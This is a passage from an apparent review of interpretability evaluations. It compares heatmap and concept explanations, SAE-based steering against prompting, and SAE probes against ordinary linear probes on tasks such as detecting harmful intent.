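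The score compares people who studied explanations with people who didn't:

Utility = accuracy after studying explanations / accuracy after studying none

In the first round of the wolf experiment, for example, people who had studied heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people without explanations, which gives a utility of 1.39. The table combines all three rounds.

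| Task | Map unrelated to the model | Six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky, for a classifier that relies on the background | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Two plant families, from leaves that can't be told apart by shape | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox, with half the images misclassified | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

The ranking of methods changed with the task. The simplest gradient heatmap tied for the worst of the six on wolves and for the best on leaves. No method helped with foxes. The study didn't account for expertise, and it acknowledges that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

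Faithfulness didn't predict usefulness either. On a common deletion test, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. The paper's explanation for the foxes is that a heatmap can highlight the ears of both species without showing the viewer which property of the ears matters.

Concept explanations are supposed to supply this, so they should do better on the foxes, but there is little evidence yet that they do. In the 2022 study described earlier, people who had to identify the properties a classifier relied on did no better with concept explanations than with a baseline without explanations. *VisionLogic* uses the prediction task for visual concepts.

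*ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with language models, which makes it practical to compare many concept explanations. It scores the concepts, their importance and the names or descriptions that a user sees together. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that these simulated users can predict answers without using the explanations. For instance, a language model that can already tell a hostile review from a friendly one might predict a classifier's answers by classifying the reviews itself.

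To guard against this, the wolf experiment used a set of images of which the classifier got half wrong, so a participant who simply named the animal would predict its decisions no better than chance. Choosing examples in the same way would make it harder for a language model to score well while ignoring the explanation.

### Steering compared with simply asking

One popular task for language models is steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. With an SAE, researchers steer by strengthening a latent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of four layers.

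A judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

Score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero. A fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores zero if the user asked for a recipe and the judge gives it a zero for following instructions.

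Wu and colleagues also tested detection, where a method must recognise texts that contain the concept. These are the average results:

| Method | Steering score | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear classifier on the activations | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
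| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest ways to compute a concept vector. It averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. With 72 texts of each kind, it beat the SAEs on both tasks.

Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from their descriptions, since using labelled texts to choose latents raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well without looking inside the model, so a good score on this detection task is little evidence that anyone has understood the network.

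Better detection didn't come with better steering. The linear classifier is the clearest example, with one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks could judge it useful or not depending on which task they chose.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the benchmark had underrated SAEs. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users attach tags such as "baseball". For each forum, they matched latents to tags by how well a latent's activity predicted the tag, then kept at most the 50 best pairs. Steering with latents from several of the forums came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but remained below prompting.

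They also found that filtering for latents with strong effects on the output made only a modest difference. Latents that respond to a topic mostly also made the model write about it, which is good evidence that their labels describe something the model can use.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker. LoRA's score comes from the original benchmark's concepts, and prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests that they are easier. Because the latents were selected, the results also don't show what a typical latent does. The method needs labelled posts, so it loses part of the SAE's main advantage, which is that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see more value in it for research than for products.

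Damage to a model's other abilities can also change whether a steering method seems useful. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthening latents involved in refusal made a model better at resisting attempts to get around its safety training, but lowered its performance on several general benchmarks, even for harmless inputs. Someone who measured only refusals would call the latents useful, even though the lost performance might rule them out for a model that serves ordinary customers.

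### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. SAEs might improve probes because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents could ignore accidental patterns in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the phrase "living room".

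In one test of usefulness, a hypothetical practitioner has five ordinary classification methods, picks the best one for each task on validation data, and then measures it on unseen test data. The practitioner then repeats the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs provide something new, the test results should improve. This is fairer than trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data.

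With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result fell slightly. SAEs did not improve the average result when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, they also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

A good result can be misleading. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

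The choice of baseline also changed the results. SAE probes that used only the last word of a text beat the baseline probes on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use the whole text and the baselines still used only the last word, the SAE probes won on 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the baselines a good way to use the whole text, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

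They also compared eight SAE designs and found only a slight improvement in the newer ones, which wasn't statistically significant. (Their tasks later became sae-probes, the most reliable metric in Chanin's review. That metric can rank SAEs, but a high rank doesn't mean an SAE beats an ordinary probe.)

Smith and colleagues chose a task with more obvious practical value, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2. They trained probes on ordinary requests and on attempts to trick the model, then tested them on new datasets and new tricks. They included innocent requests that look harmful in the test, such as one that only asks the model to repeat a dangerous-looking text in capital letters.

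An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data properly. Combinations of about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new data, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost information. Even a linear probe did worse on the new data when Smith and colleagues trained it on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This and other negative results led the team to give SAE research lower priority.

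### Useful for understanding the data

The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of intent. The researchers removed this and similar differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

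Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that a latent that separated AI-written texts from human ones responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. But the researchers could have discovered this without an SAE, by looking at the words that most activated an ordinary probe.

This kind of usefulness doesn't require a faithful explanation. Smith and colleagues point out that someone could use an SAE on one model to check data for a different model, because the aim is to learn about the data. The question-mark latent would be just as helpful even if neither model used it to produce an answer.

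### What does losing to a baseline show?

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objects that probing results don't test how well SAEs break activations down into concepts. He argues that even a perfect SAE might not yield probes that work much better on new data. He thinks the experiments instead test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a similar point about their own study.

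One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that it would have been acceptable for the SAEs to do slightly worse, but such a large gap suggests they failed to find the right concepts. This is a fair reason to choose another tool, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the explanation, because the test can't distinguish between the several possible causes that Smith and colleagues list. The SAE may have missed the concept, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts.

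Another participant in the discussion gave an example of how a faithful explanation could score worse than a probe. Suppose the model has its own concept that agrees with the human definition of "harmful" in nearly all cases, and an SAE finds it exactly. A probe trained on human labels will still detect harmful requests better, because it learns the human definition. The SAE latent would better reflect the model's own concept, so a more suitable test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

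Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody can collect the labelled data that an ordinary probe needs. For example, if all the professors in the available biographies are men and all the nurses are women, labels can't separate gender from profession. But a person could read the descriptions of the latents and remove the latents about gender. Marks and colleagues had used this method successfully, although deleting gendered words from the texts was later found to work well too. He concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the method to be valuable for harder ones.

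A sceptic in the same discussion doubts that such cases will be common if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. In the carton example, retraining was possible because anyone can paste a watermark into a photograph, and it gave the better result. Chormai and colleagues argue that their method's advantages become decisive when the misleading feature is tightly interwoven with the objects in the image, but their experiment doesn't include such a case.
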